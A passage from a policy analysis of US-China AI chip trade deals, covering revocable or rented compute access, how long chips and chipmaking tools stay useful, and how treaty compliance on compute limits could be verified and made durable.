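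Davidson would rather ban new data centres and chip factories at first and let software improve slowly, so that a collapse of the deal would leave less extra compute for a race. Kokotajlo considers this reasonable, but he thinks extra compute would help developers use safer but less efficient methods. The disagreement matters for smaller chip deals too, because negotiators who trust an off-switch may allow more chips than they would otherwise think safe, and those chips would speed up the race if the switch failed.

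Another critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, objects that Plan A has no procedure for settling disputes short of destroying compute. Radar can detect a missile launch, but experts may disagree about whether an AI project is dangerous. A government could also misuse the switch. For example, Beijing might gain by destroying both countries' compute if the American economy came to depend on AI more than China's did. Kokotajlo replied that he would welcome a better procedure, and that even this loose arrangement would be better than none.

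The host countries might refuse as well. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* quotes Kyle Corbitt, who doubts that Canadian voters would accept thousands of Chinese data centres, especially if Canada was chosen as an easy American target. Mowshowitz thinks they might if the economic benefits were large enough, and Kokotajlo would look for another host. Friedman reports that Plan A gives itself only a 3 to 15 percent chance of happening and, if it does happen, about a 48 percent chance of collapsing or being seriously impaired within ten years. Collapse is likely enough that what happens to the compute afterward is a central part of the plan.

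### Why safer access may be worth less

The central objection to all these designs is that China will commit to less in return for access that Washington can switch off. If so, making the concession safer for the United States also weakens it as an inducement.

China would value revocable access less than permanent access for two reasons. It could no longer cheat and keep the benefit, which is the purpose of the design. It would also risk losing access even if it complied. If China intended to keep its promise, only the second reason would matter to it.

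Suppose access is worth v a year to China, and the promise costs c a year to keep. A sudden cut-off would cost China a further s, because it would interrupt projects and waste software written for those chips. Let h be the chance each year that Washington cuts off access although China has complied, and δ the discount factor. China gains from joining if

v ≥ c + δhs.

With c = 1, s = 5 and δ = 0.9, the minimum value of v depends on how far China trusts Washington:

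| Yearly chance of an unjustified cut-off | Minimum yearly value of access |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 |
| 2% | 1.09 |
| 10% | 1.45 |
| 25% | 2.13 |

If China believed that Washington would cut off access only after a real breach, revocability would not make the deal worse for China. If it saw a 25 percent risk of a cut-off without a breach, the access would have to be worth more than twice the burden of the promise. Given such a risk, a larger loss s from a cut-off would make China more reluctant to join. Once China had joined, a larger s would also give it more reason to comply, since a breach would bring the same loss.

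Chinese companies were willing to rent American chips abroad before the November 2026 rule, which suggests that they valued even revocable access highly. After that rule, they would probably demand more favourable terms. Beijing might value rented access even less than the companies do, just as it valued the H200 less than they did.

Washington could reduce the risk without giving up its power to cut off access. It could promise several months' notice before any cut-off unrelated to a breach, and put money in escrow to compensate Chinese customers if it ended access without a finding that China had cheated. In the example, compensation worth 4 would reduce China's loss from 5 to 1. At a 10 percent risk of such a cut-off, the minimum value of access would drop from 1.45 to 1.09. Both sides would need an arbitrator they trusted, and the Qatar case shows why the United States should not be able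 to freeze the compensation as well as end access.

A guarantee processor might help more, because it would restrict only forbidden uses. Washington could not use a well-designed training cap to punish China over Taiwan or soybean trade. China would lose less by accepting a narrower switch, but this technology is also years away.

### Whether mutual shut-off solves the problem

Giving China a switch of its own would discourage unjustified cut-offs, but it would also discourage Washington from responding to small breaches. Suppose Chinese retaliation would do the United States 30 units of harm. Washington would not cut off China's access to gain 10 units in a trade dispute. It would still do so if a secret Chinese training run threatened 100 units of harm, but not if a smaller breach did only 20.

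Mutual shut-off therefore works only if Washington would lose more from retaliation than it could gain from abusing the switch, but less than it would lose from the breach it wants to stop. That balance may not last, because the loss from retaliation could grow from 30 to 150 as the American economy comes to depend more on AI. Washington would then tolerate even the secret training run, which is a simpler form of Davidson's objection.

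Mutual control does have a political advantage. Among the reactions Zvi Mowshowitz collected, the commentator Yishan expected China to accept equality in AI but never an agreement that made American superiority permanent. Ethereum's co-founder Vitalik Buterin considered a switch that stops everyone's compute less dangerous than one that lets a few governments cut off others and exempt themselves. A switch that only the United States controlled would raise both objections.

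But Washington has little reason to put its entire AI industry at risk to make a limited chip sale more attractive. The United States has many more chips than China, so it would have much more to lose. A smaller version might give each country control over an equal amount of the other's compute, which would make their possible losses more equal.

China can already respond to an unjustified cut-off by withholding rare earths. This gives it some protection without any new hardware, though it may also make Washington hesitate to punish a real breach.

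Rented compute is the most practical of these designs for a deal in the next few years. Washington could combine it with a notice period and compensation held in escrow, and keep the rented clusters small enough that a few months of cheating would not produce a dangerous model. Beijing would value this arrangement less than owning the same chips, so in return it would probably be more willing to accept shared testing or a chip declaration than a lasting cap on training.

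## How long transferred chips, tools and know-how stay useful

The case against trading hardware for promises rests on the assumption that what China receives stays useful for years. How long it stays useful depends on whether the United States transfers chips, chipmaking tools or know-how, and on what China makes with them.

### How fast AI chips wear out

Most of the public evidence Goedecke found for *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* suggests that AI chips last longer than that under heavy use. In February 2026 the head of Amazon's cloud business said it had never retired a server built around Nvidia's A100, a 2020 design. CoreWeave, another cloud company, has signed contracts for A100s that run into 2029, according to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*. Goedecke traced the popular claim that chips last three years at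 most under heavy use to an unnamed Google engineer, whose remark probably came from a paid interview for investors.

The best long-term data come from Titan, an American supercomputer whose 18,688 Nvidia processors ran for nearly seven years. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues, 2020) reports that they needed three rounds of repairs. Goedecke notes that more than 95 percent of the processors in the best-cooled part of the machine survived three years. After six years, survival there ranged from just over 60 percent to more than 90 percent, depending on how close a processor was to the cold air.

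Newer chips run hotter and seem to fail more often. Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, and 148 processor faults and 72 memory faults interrupted training over 54 days. Tom's Hardware calculated that this implies a failure rate of about 9 percent a year. The rate of permanent loss may be lower, because the calculation counts every fault as a dead chip and engineers can repair some faulty chips. At 9 percent a year with no repairs, about 620,000 of 750,000 H200s would still work after two years, and about 510,000 after four.

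Faults also waste computing time on healthy chips, since one failure can stop a training run that uses thousands of them. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites at best 57 hours between failures for a cluster of 3,000 chips. *Story of Two GPUs* (2025), which examined two and a half years of errors on an American research system, projected that larger systems would need 5 to 20 percent spare capacity to cope with failures. Faults would be a real problem for China, but it could manage them by keeping some of the chips it receives as spares.

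Nvidia could refuse to supply spare parts or software after a breach. Most Chinese companies still depend on CUDA, Nvidia's programming software, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP, but copies they have already installed would keep working. Nvidia could also withhold improvements. The research firm Alpine Macro argues that software advances made for new chips can also speed up old ones such as the A100, Fortune (2025) reports. Without these improvements, a Chinese cluster would keep running but be less efficient than it could have been.

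### When a working chip is no longer worth running

A chip can still work but earn too little to justify its cost. Fortune (2026) judges this by whether the chip's revenue covers its purchase price, running costs and cost of capital. Large American technology companies assume a useful life of five or six years. The investor Michael Burry thinks two or three is more realistic, while Nvidia defends four to six. The technology companies also disagree with each other. In 2025, Amazon shortened its estimate for some servers while Meta lengthened its own, the National Law Review reported.

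Rental prices have not settled how quickly old chips lose value, because they reflect supply and demand in a given month more than the age of the chips. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) cited a 70 percent fall in H100 rents, from over $8 an hour to around $2.50, as evidence that old chips lose value quickly. Over the following year the rents rose by almost 60 percent, according to 星島日報's *英偉達股價腰斬 舊款芯片租金反升六成* (2026), perhaps because credit was tight. Then The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden glut.

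American accounting is a poor guide to how long China would use an H200. Goedecke writes that companies usually scrap working chips because newer ones do more with the same electricity. By one comparison, Nvidia's B100 draws twice as much power as an A100 and does five times the work, so a company short of power should replace its A100s. China has plenty of electricity and cannot legally buy Blackwell chips such as the B100. A Chinese company would compare its old H200s with whatever Huawei could deliver, and would probably keep them running long after an American company had replaced them. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* adds that demand for open-weight models, which Chinese companies specialise in, can keep older chips useful. Ornn sells data on chip prices, so it has a stake in that market.

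Epoch AI estimates that AI chips typically last three to six years. The upper half of that range seems more likely for China.

### The shrinking weight of 750,000 H200s

A chip that works perfectly still becomes a smaller part of the total as countries add more compute. The largest sale that Washington has licensed shows how quickly. The licences that The Next Web's *US clears H200 sales to 10 Chinese firms* reported cover up to 750,000 H200s, though Beijing has let in only a small part of that. (A later report, in Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026), gave a limit of 100,000 for each buyer instead of 75,000, which would raise every share below by a third.)

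The usual unit for comparing chips is the H100-equivalent. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* defines it as a chip's speed at 8-bit operations divided by an H100's. An H200 counts as roughly one, because it differs from the H100 mainly in having more memory.

By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide, according to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 of these into China, about a third of the country's compute, which implies a Chinese total of about 2 million. The 750,000 H200s would therefore equal 3.75 percent of world compute and 37.5 percent of China's. The Chinese percentage is less certain and could be from about 27 to 50 percent, because the estimate of smuggled chips ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

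If total compute doubles every d months, a share that starts at s₀ falls after t months to

s₀ × 2^(−t/d).

Gan assumes that total computing power doubles every six months, which would cut the H200s' share to a sixteenth of its original size after two years. That growth rate now looks too fast. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of newly sold chips has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months. If sales continue on that path, total computing power will grow at about the same rate, and the H200s' share will fall to about a sixth of its original size after two years and a sixteenth after three.

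China's compute has probably grown more slowly than the world's. Epoch AI found that Chinese companies' share of global compute had fallen to just over 5 percent by the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips. The last column of the table therefore uses an illustrative doubling time of 12 months.

| Years after delivery | Compared with world compute, doubling every 6 months | Compared with world compute, doubling every 9 months | Compared with Chinese compute, doubling every 9 months | Compared with Chinese compute, doubling every 12 months |
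|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.8% | 3.8% | 38% | 38% |
| 1 | 0.9% | 1.5% | 15% | 19% |
| 2 | 0.2% | 0.6% | 6% | 9% |
| 3 | 0.06% | 0.2% | 2% | 5% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 2% |

The table starts from the stock at the end of 2025, so chips that arrived in December 2026 would begin at about the second row. It also leaves out chip failures, which matter much less than growth. Over two years, failures would remove about 17 percent of the chips, while growth at the nine-month rate would reduce their relative weight by 84 percent.

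The shipment looks smaller than it is when measured as a share of world compute, because most of the world's chips are spread among many owners. Huawei's largest known AI data centre, at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, holds about 81,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. The full H200 order would be more than nine times as large and, judging by the comparison with Horinger in Epoch AI's *AI chips*, about two thirds the size of the world's biggest AI data centre. But the record for the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, Epoch AI reports, and after two more years at that pace the order would equal about 6 percent of the largest site.

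The analysis above compares China with its rivals. Measured against a fixed level of danger, such as a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, old chips become more capable with age because algorithms improve. *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan 2025) cites research showing that algorithmic progress halves the compute needed for a given capability about every eight months. At that rate, after two years the 620,000 surviving H200s could train a model that would have required about 5 million H200s on the day of delivery. A cap on compute alone would not prevent this unless negotiators kept lowering it, though a pause that also stopped research on algorithms would prevent much of it.

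### Models and findings outlast the hardware

China would use imported chips to make things it could keep after the chips failed, such as trained models. A model with a trillion parameters is a file of about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Training it may take tens of thousands of chips, but eight H200s have 1,128 gigabytes of memory in total, just enough to hold one copy. If the United States somehow recovered every other chip it had sold, China could still run the model on those eight, though not for millions of users.

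Research findings stay useful longer than any one model. A developer that uses months of computing to learn which training methods work does not have to repeat the failed experiments on its next cluster. It would have to adapt some of the work to Huawei's chips and software, but the main result would still apply. Egan points out that such findings also spread in ways that governments find hard to control, including through published models, distillation and conversations between researchers.

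Models go out of date. DeepSeek's R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 and was released a little over four months after it. But an old model can generate training data for its successor or help with the research behind it, so part of its value carries over to the next one.

China seems likely to use H200s for this kind of work. The House committee reports that Chinese companies are moving low-end work to domestic chips while using the H200s they obtain to keep their best models competitive. It quotes Wei Shaojun, a leader of China's semiconductor industry association, as saying that the purpose of importing is "to catch up better". A shipment equal to a few percent of world compute could therefore affect Chinese frontier models more than its size suggests, and those models would remain after the chips stopped being useful.

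### Chipmaking tools and the people who maintain them

Chipmaking tools last far longer than chips. ASML introduced its PAS 5500 lithography machine in 1991, and factories still use it for simpler products. A tool also keeps producing chips, so its effect on compute grows each year, while the effect of a chip shipment declines.

As the House committee points out, a tool needs constant upkeep, and much of that comes from the foreign company that built it. In principle, the United States and its allies could withdraw that help after a sale, making the tool less useful.

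The experience of two Chinese memory makers suggests that how long transferred tools stay useful can depend heavily on when the supplier's support ends. In October 2018 the United States blacklisted Fujian Jinhua, which was preparing for mass production. American toolmakers withdrew their engineers, and the project stalled within months. YMTC lost its American support engineers after the controls of October 2022, but by then it had working production lines and experienced staff. It kept making memory chips and later released more advanced ones.

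Chinese factories have since found other ways to maintain their lithography machines. The committee cites a Financial Times report from December 2025 that they were upgrading older ASML systems using second-hand components and engineers from outside firms. The upgraded systems were good enough to sustain production of advanced smartphone and AI chips without any new restricted machines. Stockpiles also help. China spent $38 billion on products and services from major foreign toolmakers in 2024, and its share of ASML's sales of deep ultraviolet lithography systems, the generation below the most advanced, rose from 26 percent in 2022 to 70 percent in 2024.

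Washington would also struggle to learn what had happened to a tool. American officials need Chinese permission for an inspection, and Chinese security staff escort them. Arranging an inspection can take weeks or months, during which a factory could move or upgrade the tool.

The committee supports the MATCH Act's ban on servicing, which could make machines that China already owns less useful if the Dutch and Japanese governments cooperated. But nobody knows how long SMIC's production lines would run without ASML's engineers. YMTC's experience suggests that output would decline slowly or stop growing, and that Chinese engineers would use the time to find substitutes.

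The most advanced lithography systems might be easier to disable in this way, because ASML is their only maker and each costs more than $100 million. But selling them would still have effects that a later servicing ban could not reverse. AI Frontiers argues that if SMIC had received its first one in 2019, Beijing would probably have invested more in the industry and Western chipmakers less. Chinese makers of high-bandwidth memory would also have advanced faster. Fewer Western factories would have been built, and withdrawing ASML's engineers in 2026 would not have changed that.

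### What engineers learn by running a factory

A factory makes an advanced chip in hundreds of steps, and a mistake at any step can ruin the chip. If there are 500 steps and each succeeds 99.5 percent of the time, about 8 percent of the chips will work. If engineers raise each step's success rate to 99.8 percent, the share rises to 37 percent, and the same machines produce more than four times as many working chips. Real defects are less regular, but the example shows why small improvements matter so much.

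Engineers find those improvements mostly by making chips. They run a batch, look for defects, change a temperature or a gas flow and try again. Economists call this learning by doing. In the 1990s Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow estimated that makers of memory chips cut their costs by about 20 percent each time their cumulative output doubled. Chinese factories have a lot to gain from it. McGuire's two cases for Huawei differ partly because one assumes that 10 percent of dies work and the other assumes 30 percent. Export controls can't stop SMIC's engineers from moving towards the higher figure on machines they already have.

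A government can order its companies to withdraw their engineers from a Chinese factory, as the United States did in 2022, but the local staff remember what the engineers taught them. The knowledge also moves between companies. Huawei is building its own factories and working with SMIC on manufacturing methods, according to SemiAnalysis. The House committee says Chinese toolmakers such as Naura and AMEC are moving their equipment onto more advanced production lines, where they can learn which features their customers need. Foreign tools that help SMIC produce chips may therefore also help Chinese companies develop replacements for those tools.

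Know-how can still lose value. Irwin and Klenow found that what companies learned from one generation of memory chips helped them little with the next. This applies less to China, because export controls have kept its factories on one generation for years. Epoch AI describes Huawei as stuck with roughly the same class of manufacturing process and planning to get more out of it by stacking circuits vertically. While that continues, what the factories learn one year will stay useful the next.

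### What this means for the order of a trade

The table ranks the four transfers from easiest to hardest to reverse. The ranking is a judgement based on what Washington could do after a breach and how quickly each transfer would lose importance if Washington did nothing.

| Transfer | What Washington could do after a breach | How its importance fades |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Withhold software improvements and further chips | Share of world compute halves about every nine months |
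| Chipmaking tools | Withhold parts and servicing, if allies agree | Over a decade or more, or sooner without upkeep |
| Trained models and research findings | Nothing | Models date quickly, but much of what they contributed survives in later ones |
| Manufacturing know-how | Nothing | Slowly, while China keeps using the same generation of process |

If Washington transfers anything, it should start with chips. If China broke its promise and kept a modest shipment, those chips would be a small part of the world's computing power within three years. Chips that run finished models well but train new ones poorly would be safer, because answering customers' questions produces less of lasting value than training a model does. The two uses overlap, though, since developers also use finished models to produce training data.

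Servicing is the only concession on tools that the United States and its allies could later withdraw. They could, for example, permit repairs at a particular factory for six months at a time. The factory would still keep the chips it made and the experience its staff gained, and it might stockpile parts while the permission lasted. New tools, and training in how to use them, should come last in any schedule of concessions or be left out of it.

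The ranking changes if the competition in AI is short. If the H200s' share of world compute halves every nine months, half of their total contribution, measured by that share, comes in the first nine months after delivery, and 84 percent in the first two years. The chips might be obsolete for China after four years, but if the two countries were competing to build a decisive system within two, China would have gotten most of the benefit by then. Gan's baseline pause lasts less than 19 months, and nearly all the chips delivered at its start would still be running at its end, so a chip sale would be effectively permanent in a contest of that length.

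A factory needs time to install chipmaking tools and longer to reach full production, so selling them would add little compute in the first year or two, whereas chips are ready to use on arrival. The Council on Foreign Relations estimated that three million H200s sold in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. People who expect AI to become decisive very soon should therefore worry more about chip sales than tool sales, while those who expect the competition to last for decades should worry most about tools and the skills that come with them.

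The US government could still choose when to deliver the chips, even if it did not know which of these it faced. Each nine-month delay would halve a shipment's share of world compute, so chips delivered at the end of a two-year pause would represent about a sixth of the share they would have at the start. China would also value late chips less, but perhaps not by as much, because their value to a Chinese buyer depends on how fast Huawei improves rather than how fast the rest of the world adds compute. Tying the size of the reward to Nvidia's newest chip would preserve China's reason to wait, but the US would lose the protection of the shipment's shrinking share.

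## Whether promises can be made costly to withdraw

China can abandon any promise, but keeping one for a while can have effects that abandoning it would not undo, such as shared information, lost time or rebuilt data centres. The longer these effects last, the stronger the case for giving up chips to obtain them.

### What would remain after a withdrawal

The table ranks Chinese commitments from least to most durable. The ranking is a judgement.

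| Commitment | How China could undo it | What the United States would keep |
|---|---|---|
| Public statement | Ignore it | Nothing |
| Incident reports | Stop sending them | Reports it had already received |
| Limit on releasing models | Release a model | The delay before the release |
| Training cap or pause | Start a larger training run | The months of restraint |
| Chip registry | Stop updating it and move the chips | A list that goes out of date |
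| Chips in monitored sites with restricted connections | Expel the inspectors and rewire the sites | Some time to respond |
| Published research | It could only stop publishing more | Everything already published |
| Dismantled chips or factories | Replace them | The time that replacement takes |

The joint statement on human control of military AI, which Udinmwen reported in November, belongs in the top row. The United States might not notice if China abandoned it. The incident channel described in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) is slightly better, because the United States could still use any warnings it had already received.

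A chip registry would list each chip's identity, owner and location. China could not take that information back, but it could move the chips and acquire new ones. If Chinese compute doubled every year, a complete registry would cover half of it after one year without updates and a quarter after two.

Moving chips into monitored data centres would make them hard to remove secretly. But China could still expel the inspectors and start a forbidden training run there the same day, unless it first had to change the equipment. Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart describe one way to make such a change necessary in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. A data centre would divide its chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The chips could still answer text questions, but the groups would struggle to train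 a large model together, because training requires them to exchange huge updates.

Suppose each update for a trillion-parameter model takes up two terabytes, and each group of chips can send one gigabit per second. One update would take about 4.4 hours to send, so a run with 100,000 updates would take about 50 years. But newer training methods exchange updates less often. If the groups exchanged them once every 500 steps, the transfers would take just 37 days, so the connections would have to be much slower to prevent the run. To restore fast connections after expelling the inspectors, China would need to install new cables and switches, which might take only weeks if it had them in stock.

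Published research is harder to withdraw. Planned Obsolescence, a blog by an employee of METR, which assesses risks from AI models, praised the research transparency in Plan A. Under the plan, almost anything one AI researcher could see would be public, so outsiders could check compliance without guessing in advance which questions to ask. The blog acknowledges that American companies would lose very valuable secrets and the United States would lose much of its lead. Chinese companies are behind, so their research would probably be worth less to the United States than American research would be to China.

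Physical changes can outlast the agreement that required them. Under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed almost 2,700 missiles. Neither side got those missiles back when the treaty ended in 2019. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* recounts that the INF Treaty and two others that had stabilised relations between Russia and the West had collapsed by 2023, when Russia suspended its participation in the transparency process of New START, another nuclear arms treaty.

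### How ready the checks are

The table gives Scher and Thiergart's estimates of how long several methods would take to prepare if governments made a serious effort, with gaps filled from other research. The last column is a judgement.

| Method | Chinese consent | Time needed to prepare | How soon it might reveal a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Needed | Under a year | Only when other evidence contradicts it |
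| Inspectors who count chips | Needed | Under a year | At the next visit |
| Monitoring of everything that enters or leaves a data centre | Needed | Under two years | Within days, at declared sites |
| Location checks by signal timing | Needed for chips already in China | Two to four years | Within hours, if the chip's key is secure |
| Devices that check what chips are computing | Needed | One to five years | Within days or weeks |
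| Satellite images | Not needed | Under a year | During construction, for large sites |
| Spies and intercepted messages | Not needed | Already in use | Unpredictable |
| Whistleblowers | Needed for legal protection inside China | Little preparation | Unpredictable |

Scher and Thiergart propose tracking chips from the factory onwards instead of relying on a search for secret data centres. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips, and a satellite image is unlikely to show whether a data centre contains AI chips.

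Inspectors can check a company's chip count by sampling. Suppose a company declares 100,000 chips and secretly removes 1,000. If inspectors ask to see 300 chips chosen at random from the list, they have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing. Sampling would not reveal chips the company never declared, so to find those, inspectors would need production records, intelligence or a whistleblower.

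Establishing what the chips are doing is harder. An operator could log the chips' work, and inspectors could repeat part of that work in a data centre that both governments trust. If the results matched and the logged work accounted for nearly all the available computing time, too little would remain for a forbidden training run. No such data centre exists yet, and the method requires access to the operator's code. As a cruder fallback, the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires owners to switch off any AI hardware whose use inspectors cannot adequately verify.

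*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check large projects, those using thousands of chips for several months. Three rely on technology in or near the chips, and cheaters could probably get around these until researchers make substantial progress. The other three are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and intelligence work. Governments could start these much sooner, but nobody knows how well they would work against a state determined to hide a project.

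Suppose 200 people know about a secret training run, and each independently has a 0.5 percent chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance that at least one of them reports it is 63 percent over a year, but only 22 percent over three months. If Beijing picked staff who were more loyal, each with a 0.05 percent chance of reporting it in a year, the yearly figure would fall to about 10 percent.

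*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) compares combined methods to stacked slices of Swiss cheese, where one slice covers the holes in another. This works only if the methods have different weaknesses. The cameras, the chip count and the workload checks would all miss an undeclared building, so intelligence and whistleblowers are essential even in a deal that allows extensive inspections.

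Technical methods of verification were still immature in late 2026. In August the Institute for Progress urged the American government to organise a consortium to build prototypes, test hardware and construct one fully verifiable data centre. In November *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026) found that the available mechanisms varied in maturity and needed more research and testing. The paper's team includes both Chinese and Western researchers, which may help because an agreement needs methods that both governments trust.

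### Whether a warning would come in time

Satellites, spies and intercepted messages are the only monitoring methods that work entirely without Chinese consent. A Chinese engineer could also contact a foreign government without permission, but at enormous personal risk. These sources would probably reveal a very large new data centre before it opened, but might miss a forbidden training run in an existing one for months.

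How much this matters depends on the response Washington plans. It can end rented access within minutes of deciding to, and cancel the next chip delivery before it ships. Resuming a race after a pause takes longer. Suppose inspectors visit every three months, the governments spend two months arguing about the evidence, and American companies need another month to restart their research. Up to six months could pass between the breach and the response. In Gan's baseline, a six-month delay would be short enough after a one-year pause, when catch-up time is 8.6 months, but too long after a two-year pause, when catch-up time is 5.7 months.

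Two months of argument may be an optimistic estimate. NIPP (2026), an American defence think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington is usually "loath to call out and seriously act upon" violations because it wants to protect the agreement. Washington's tolerance of Chinese shortfalls in the trade truce fits this pattern. Better sensors would not fix this reluctance, which strengthens the case for quotas that expire by default.

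### Why an honest country might refuse inspectors

Rivals could often save money by agreeing to limit their weapons, but they rarely do. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that rivals hold back mainly because the information inspectors gather to prove a country's compliance may also help its rival to attack it or to win an arms race. Fear of cheating does not fully explain why such agreements are rare, because a country could admit enough inspectors to prove that it was complying.

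An agreement therefore has to meet two requirements. Monitoring must be good enough to deter cheating, but it must not reveal so much that the monitoring country would rather exploit the information than keep the agreement. In Coe and Vaynman's model, monitoring can deter a country from cheating only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k.

Here λ is the chance that secret arming succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the rival detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is what the two countries save by having a deal, G is what a cheating country gains if it succeeds instead of facing punishment, k is the cost of trying, and δ is the discount factor. The left side is the most a cheating country can expect to lose, and the right side is its temptation to cheat.

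Suppose S is 2, G is 4, k is 0.1 and δ is 0.9. If cheating has a 20 percent chance of success, the rival needs at least an 18 percent chance of detecting it. That minimum rises to 57 percent if cheating has a 40 percent chance of success. As algorithms improve, a small secret project becomes more likely to succeed, so a limit on AI would need increasingly thorough monitoring, which makes the second requirement harder to meet.

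Iraq illustrates the conflict between the two requirements. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspectors, who wanted access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the office that ran his personal security. The United States was then trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. A Chinese refusal to admit inspectors would likewise be weak evidence of a secret AI project.

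Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could easily count in the shipyards. They failed to limit air forces, partly because a factory that made civilian aircraft could quickly switch to bombers. AI chips are more like those factories, since the same chip can run a shopping assistant or help design a weapon. A very large data centre is more like a warship because it is harder to hide. Scher and Thiergart think searches for secret sites might work for data centres with more than about 50,000 AI chips. A limit on sites of that size might need few inspectors, though China could spread its chips among smaller sites.

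Counting chips reveals much less than examining the code they run, which could expose a company's best methods or a military project. But even a count would show American negotiators how badly China needed more chips, so they could demand more for the next delivery. It might also reveal smuggling routes for American officials to close, and the chips' locations would help anyone planning sabotage. American companies would object to Chinese inspectors for some of the same reasons.

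Negotiators can sometimes design inspections that reveal less. In the INF talks, the United States first proposed inspections at almost any missile facility, then realised it could not accept them itself. The two sides agreed on narrower inspections, including a sensor at a Soviet factory that could detect a banned missile without revealing details of permitted ones.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes a similar idea for AI chips. An auditor sends mathematical challenges to randomly chosen chips that are supposed to be idle. A late answer suggests that the chip may be busy with undeclared work, but does not reveal what that work is. A neutral inspectorate could also help, if each government believed the other had not infiltrated it.

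In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that political change can make arms control possible because uncertainty about a rival's domestic politics makes countries more willing to take risks. Countries that had relied on informal understandings may hedge with a lightly monitored agreement, while those that had expected deception may risk one with intensive checks. Washington and Beijing seem closer to the second case, so a small pilot of intensive inspections would be more promising than a broad agreement based on trust.

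### How the stronger country could show restraint

Beijing also has to consider how the United States would use a lead that an agreement helped it keep. Patell and Guest doubt that a public pledge not to threaten rivals' survival would be enough.

Spending a lot of money now to signal good intentions would not work either. An aggressive government would also pay, to keep its rivals from attacking until it was strong enough to dominate them.

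Patell and Guest find it more promising for the United States to put up something valuable that it would lose if it broke its promise. It could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them over the internet. If the United States threatened a rival's survival, the host country could seize or destroy the chips. The chips could stay abroad indefinitely because American companies would still be using them, whereas a deposit of money must eventually be returned and would then stop being a deterrent.

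The deposit might have to be enormous to outweigh the benefits of dominating the world, and the United States might try to take it back by force. A fixed number of chips would also become a smaller share of American compute each year, so the United States would have to promise a percentage of its compute instead.

Other measures need no new technology. The United States could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how American models should behave. Congress could also oversee secret weapons programmes more closely and require the president to consult it before a first strike. A later government could reverse any of these measures, but they do not have to remove all of Beijing's doubt to be useful. Suppose Beijing sees a 40 percent chance that AI can give one country a decisive advantage, a 50 percent chance that the United States would be that country,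 and a 50 percent chance that it would then threaten China's survival. The overall risk is 10 percent. Measures that halved only the last figure would reduce the overall risk to 5 percent, which might be enough to affect Beijing's decision about joining a pause.

A believable promise of restraint could therefore replace some of the chips in a trade. It would transfer no hardware and would weaken one of Beijing's reasons for trying to catch up.

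### Binding a later president

China would also want to know that chip access would survive the next election. Congress could require the Commerce Department to approve a set quota of chips as long as inspectors found China in compliance. A president who disliked the law could not repeal it alone, but could delay licences, dispute the inspectors' findings or declare a national emergency. Presidents ran most of the export control system under emergency powers from 2001 to 2018, after the previous law had lapsed. Congress could try to rule out these moves, but a later Congress could change the law. Congress is currently considering the AI Overwatch Act, which would do the opposite and stop a president from approving sales.

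A treaty would show broader agreement because it needs the support of two thirds of the Senate. But presidents have left treaties without asking the Senate. George W. Bush withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and Trump from the INF Treaty in 2019. In 2023 Congress barred the president from leaving NATO without either a two-thirds vote of the Senate or a new law. Congress could protect a chip treaty in the same way, although the courts have not ruled on whether such a restriction is constitutional.

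A long-term contract between Nvidia and a Chinese company would by itself give the company little security, because Nvidia would still need export licences. An agreement between the governments might give it more. In January 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, President Carter blocked the sale of 17 million tons of grain to the Soviet Union. He still allowed the 8 million tons that a 1975 agreement had guaranteed. But a president would find it harder to keep supplying AI chips in a crisis, since they have more military uses than grain does.

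The American government could also sign a contract that made it pay compensation if it ended access when the Chinese side had not broken the deal. In *Winstar* (1996), the Supreme Court held the government liable for breaking its contracts with savings banks when Congress changed the banking rules. A Chinese buyer could expect only money from such a contract, not chips. It might also doubt that an American court would side with it, though holding the money in escrow abroad would help.

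By lowering the risk of an unjustified cut-off, these measures could make access much more attractive. But if a law protected Chinese access too well, a president could not respond to a real breach. The protection should therefore lapse, without needing Beijing's agreement, when inspectors report a serious violation or China refuses to admit them.

### What could justify giving up chips for good

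China could not take back test results, a completed pause or a chip declaration that inspectors have already checked, so each could justify a delivery of chips, which cannot be taken back either. The size of the delivery should depend on how long the benefit lasts. A declaration that will be half out of date in a year might justify a small number of H200s, while a verified pause by China's leading developers could justify many more.

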